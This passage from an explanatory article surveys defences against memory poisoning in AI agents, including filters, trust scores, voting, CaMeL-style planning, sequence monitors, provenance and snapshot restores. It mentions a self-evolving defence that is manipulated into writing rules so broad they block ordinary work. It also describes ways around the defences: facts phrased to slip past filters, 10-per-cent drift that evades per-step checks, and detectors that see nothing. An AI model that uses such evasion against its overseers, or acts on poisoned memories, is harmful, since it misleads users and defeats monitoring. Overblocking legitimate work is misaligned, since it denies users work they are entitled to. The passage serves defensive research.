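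The third level uses seven scores. One rates whether the memory could change the agent's behaviour, and a bad score there is enough to reject the memory. A second model then checks whether the first appears to have been deceived by the text it was judging. This level admitted an average of 15 per cent of the attacks on GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but 77 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble with the longer checklist. Torres and colleagues then added a screen at retrieval, which removes irrelevant memories, instructions from untrusted sources and claims that contradict trusted records. With both defences in place, the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour fell below 12 per cent on three models and to 20 per cent on Llama.

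A real change of address contradicts an old record just as a false one does, so a strict filter could reject it and leave the agent with outdated information. To test for this, the researchers included changed deadlines and contact details in their test of normal use. On A-MEM, the stricter settings lowered the score for matching the reference answer by at most 0.04 on models other than Llama. That loss is small, though a simulated week contains far fewer unusual but genuine messages than a real inbox. The strictest setting also requires two model calls for each new memory.

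Torres and colleagues acknowledge that AM-Sentry has not been tested against an attacker who adapts to it, and they chose the weights in its formulas by intuition. An attacker who knew the second level's rules could get past it by phrasing everything as a fact. The third level has no such obvious gap, but the results with the optimised warning on Kimi suggest caution about any filter tested against only one family of attacks.

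The security company Forcepoint proposes something similar. According to IT Pro, its framework gives each memory a risk score based on several signals, and the system can then reject a risky memory, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it. Quarantine is the most useful option for doubtful cases because it keeps the memory out of the model's context but available if it turns out to be genuine. Asking the user works only if questions are rare and the user can tell whether the memory is genuine. This is a vendor's proposal based on rules of thumb, without a measured detection rate.

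Another approach controls who may write to memory, without checking the content. *MutMem* (2026) requires cryptographic authorisation for changes to memory. The defences compared in *MEMSAD* include a watermark, which caught every planted record in simulation with no false alarms. But *MEMSAD* warns that the watermark fails silently when an agent's automatic saving bypasses the controlled route into memory. Authorisation also fails to stop a falsehood if a hostile email causes an agent with write permission to save it, because the record will carry a valid signature.

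Defences that learn can also be attacked. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a defence that writes a new rule after each attack it observes. The attacker stages a real attack that leads the defence to write a rule so broad that it also blocks ordinary work, and he never touches the stored rules himself. The rule does stop the original attack, so a test of security alone would count it as a success.

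### Trust scores and where to set the threshold

Sunil and colleagues' system checks records both before storing them and when retrieving them. It gives each candidate record a trust score from 0 to 1, based on whether the code looks safe, whether the answer is relevant and correct, and whether the text contains known phrases for redirecting one patient's records to another. It stores only records with a high score. At retrieval, it lowers the scores of older records and leaves out any that fall below a threshold.

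Two versions of the health-records agent received 101 poisoned queries. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate records reached the memory check. None scored above 0.4, and the system rejected them all, including harmless ones, which kept out the poison but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of the 82 were poisoned.

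Sunil and colleagues recommend careful calibration of the threshold, but this could not have helped with Gemini's scores. Every rejected record scored 0.40 or less and every accepted one scored 1.0, so any threshold between those values would have left the same 54 false records in memory. The scores were wrong even though the checks included comparison with the correct answers, which an operator normally doesn't have. The same model ran the agent and judged its output, so an argument that misled the agent into redirecting a patient's records could mislead the judge as well.

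Lowering trust in records as they age, because older information is more likely to be outdated or corrupt, could also make matters worse. An attacker's record is often newer than the one it contradicts, so this rule would rank a false statement from yesterday above a true note from last year, even if the note records something that doesn't become less true with time, such as an allergy.

The researchers suggest checking redirected patient numbers against a database that the agent cannot change. This check doesn't rely on a model's judgement and should work wherever an authoritative record exists, but no database records user preferences, such as whether someone prefers KitchenAid mixers. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, the student project with the finance assistant, Arora and Menon also credit an authoritative record with much of their assistant's resistance,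 although removing the account ledger raised the attack's success only slightly.

### Limiting what a retrieved record can do

Some defences assume that poison will reach the model and try to limit its influence. RobustRAG has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, so a false passage can affect only one of them. If three of five passages support the right answer and one is false, the right answer wins by three to one.

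How well voting works depends on how many genuine passages hold the answer. PoisonedRAG filled nearly all five places with planted passages, so a vote among them would confirm the false answer. Isolation also causes problems when no single passage is enough. To find out when a film's director died, the model may need one passage that names the director and another that gives the date. Voting is also poorly suited to personal memories, because a preference usually appears in one record, so there is often no genuine record to outvote a false one.

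CaMeL, a 2025 design, protects an agent's actions from the text it reads. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model extracts information from emails and web pages but cannot use tools. Each piece of information has a label recording its source, and fixed rules check the labels before the agent acts. An instruction on a web page to forward the user's files has no effect, because the plan contains no such step.

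Applied to memory, this would stop a stored instruction from starting an action by itself, provided that the system still treated the record as outside data. It would not detect a false value. If the user asks for an email to Anna and the memory holds an attacker's address for her, the plan is correct but the email goes to the attacker. A rule could refuse addresses that came from a stranger's message, but only if the system saved the source with the memory and kept it through every later summary. Rules about actions would also miss a false preference that only changes the model's advice. These restrictions can also block legitimate requests such as "do what the email says", where the user wants the text to determine the plan.

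Another option is to watch the agent for suspicious behaviour after retrieval. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tests a detector that sees only the names, order and number of an agent's tool calls. This detector can work only where the agent retrieves memories through a visible tool call. Hermes puts its saved notes into the prompt automatically, so the detector would have no retrieval to observe. Classifiers that read the text can fail too. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) reports that AprielGuard, a classifier the software company ServiceNow meant to cover memory poisoning in particular, detected nothing in 340 evaluations.

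### Changes too small to notice

A defence that examines one record or one step at a time can miss an attack made of many small changes. Suppose an agent's memory says that it may approve purchases of up to $100, and a filter rejects any change of more than 20 per cent. An attacker who raises the limit by 10 per cent at a time never triggers the filter, and after 25 changes the limit is $1,083. Comparing each change with the original limit would stop the attacker at the second step, but it would also block a company that had good reasons to make the same two increases.

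Researchers at the University of Calgary studied 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks, and one of the researchers describes the work in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. The attacks fell into four groups: chain poisoning, rewriting the agent's policies, backdoors that wait for a trigger, and slow drift. Backdoors and slow drift could pass evaluations that looked only at individual steps, because the agent behaved normally until a late stage. The study appeared in the journal IEEE Access, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026). According to the same report, a test should follow the whole sequence from the memory write to later tool use, and should not end as soon as it finds suspicious content.

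Researchers constructed these attacks, so the number of them doesn't show how common such attacks are. A monitor of whole sequences may not work well in practice, because memories also drift without an attacker. *The Misattribution Gap* accounts for this in its experiments by running the same agent with a memory that contains only its own harmless output, and comparing the drift in the two. An operator has no clean version of a user's real memory to compare against, and would have to estimate normal drift from other users, whose habits may differ.

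### Finding the false record and removing it

An operator who notices bad answers may not suspect the memory. *The Misattribution Gap* is named for cases where poisoning looks like a fault in the model. Replacing or retraining the model would then leave the false record in place, where it could cause more bad answers.

An operator who suspects the memory can rerun the task, leaving out one retrieved record each time, and see when the answer changes. With five retrieved records, this takes five reruns of the whole task. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out this drawback and aims to estimate each record's effect while the agent is in service. Removing one record at a time also has trouble with duplicates. If two records contain the same falsehood, leaving out either one changes nothing, so both appear harmless. The operator would have to leave out both together, which with five records means testing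 up to ten pairs.

Copies are also why deletion fails. In some of Yang and colleagues' Graphiti runs, later tasks retrieved only copies of the poison, so deleting the original would not have helped.

Good provenance would let the operator find the copies. For every new record, the system could save a list of the records in the agent's context at the time. After an attack, the operator would delete the original, every record written with it in context, every record written with those in context, and so on.

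The list would grow quickly. Suppose a tenth of the records are on it and the agent retrieves five at random for its next task. The chance that at least one of the five is on the list, which puts the new record there too, is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

Most of these new records would be harmless, because retrieving a false record often has no effect. An operator who deleted all of them could lose much of the memory to remove a few falsehoods, but deleting only the records that looked wrong would mean relying on the same judgement that had missed the attack.

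Summaries also make it hard to label where a memory came from. Suppose a system condenses nine notes from the user and one from a stranger's email into a single paragraph. If it labels the paragraph as the user's, it hides the stranger's part. Labelling it as untrusted is safer, but after enough summaries most of the memory would carry that label, and the label would no longer help. Keeping a source for each sentence would avoid both problems, but it would make records longer and limit how the system could merge them.

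Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole memory, removes the poison and all its traces at once if the snapshot predates the attack. As with a saved recurrent state, restoring it also erases everything the system has learned since. To choose a clean snapshot, the operator needs to know when the attack happened, and a dormant record gives no sign of that until it takes effect.

Rebuilding the memory from an old snapshot and the original inputs, without the hostile document, would keep more. This works best for facts that came directly from the user and less well for an agent's log, because the agent might have acted differently without the poison and there is no record of what would have happened then. Rebuilding also requires the operator to keep the transcripts and files that the memories came from, including conversations that users may have wanted to delete.
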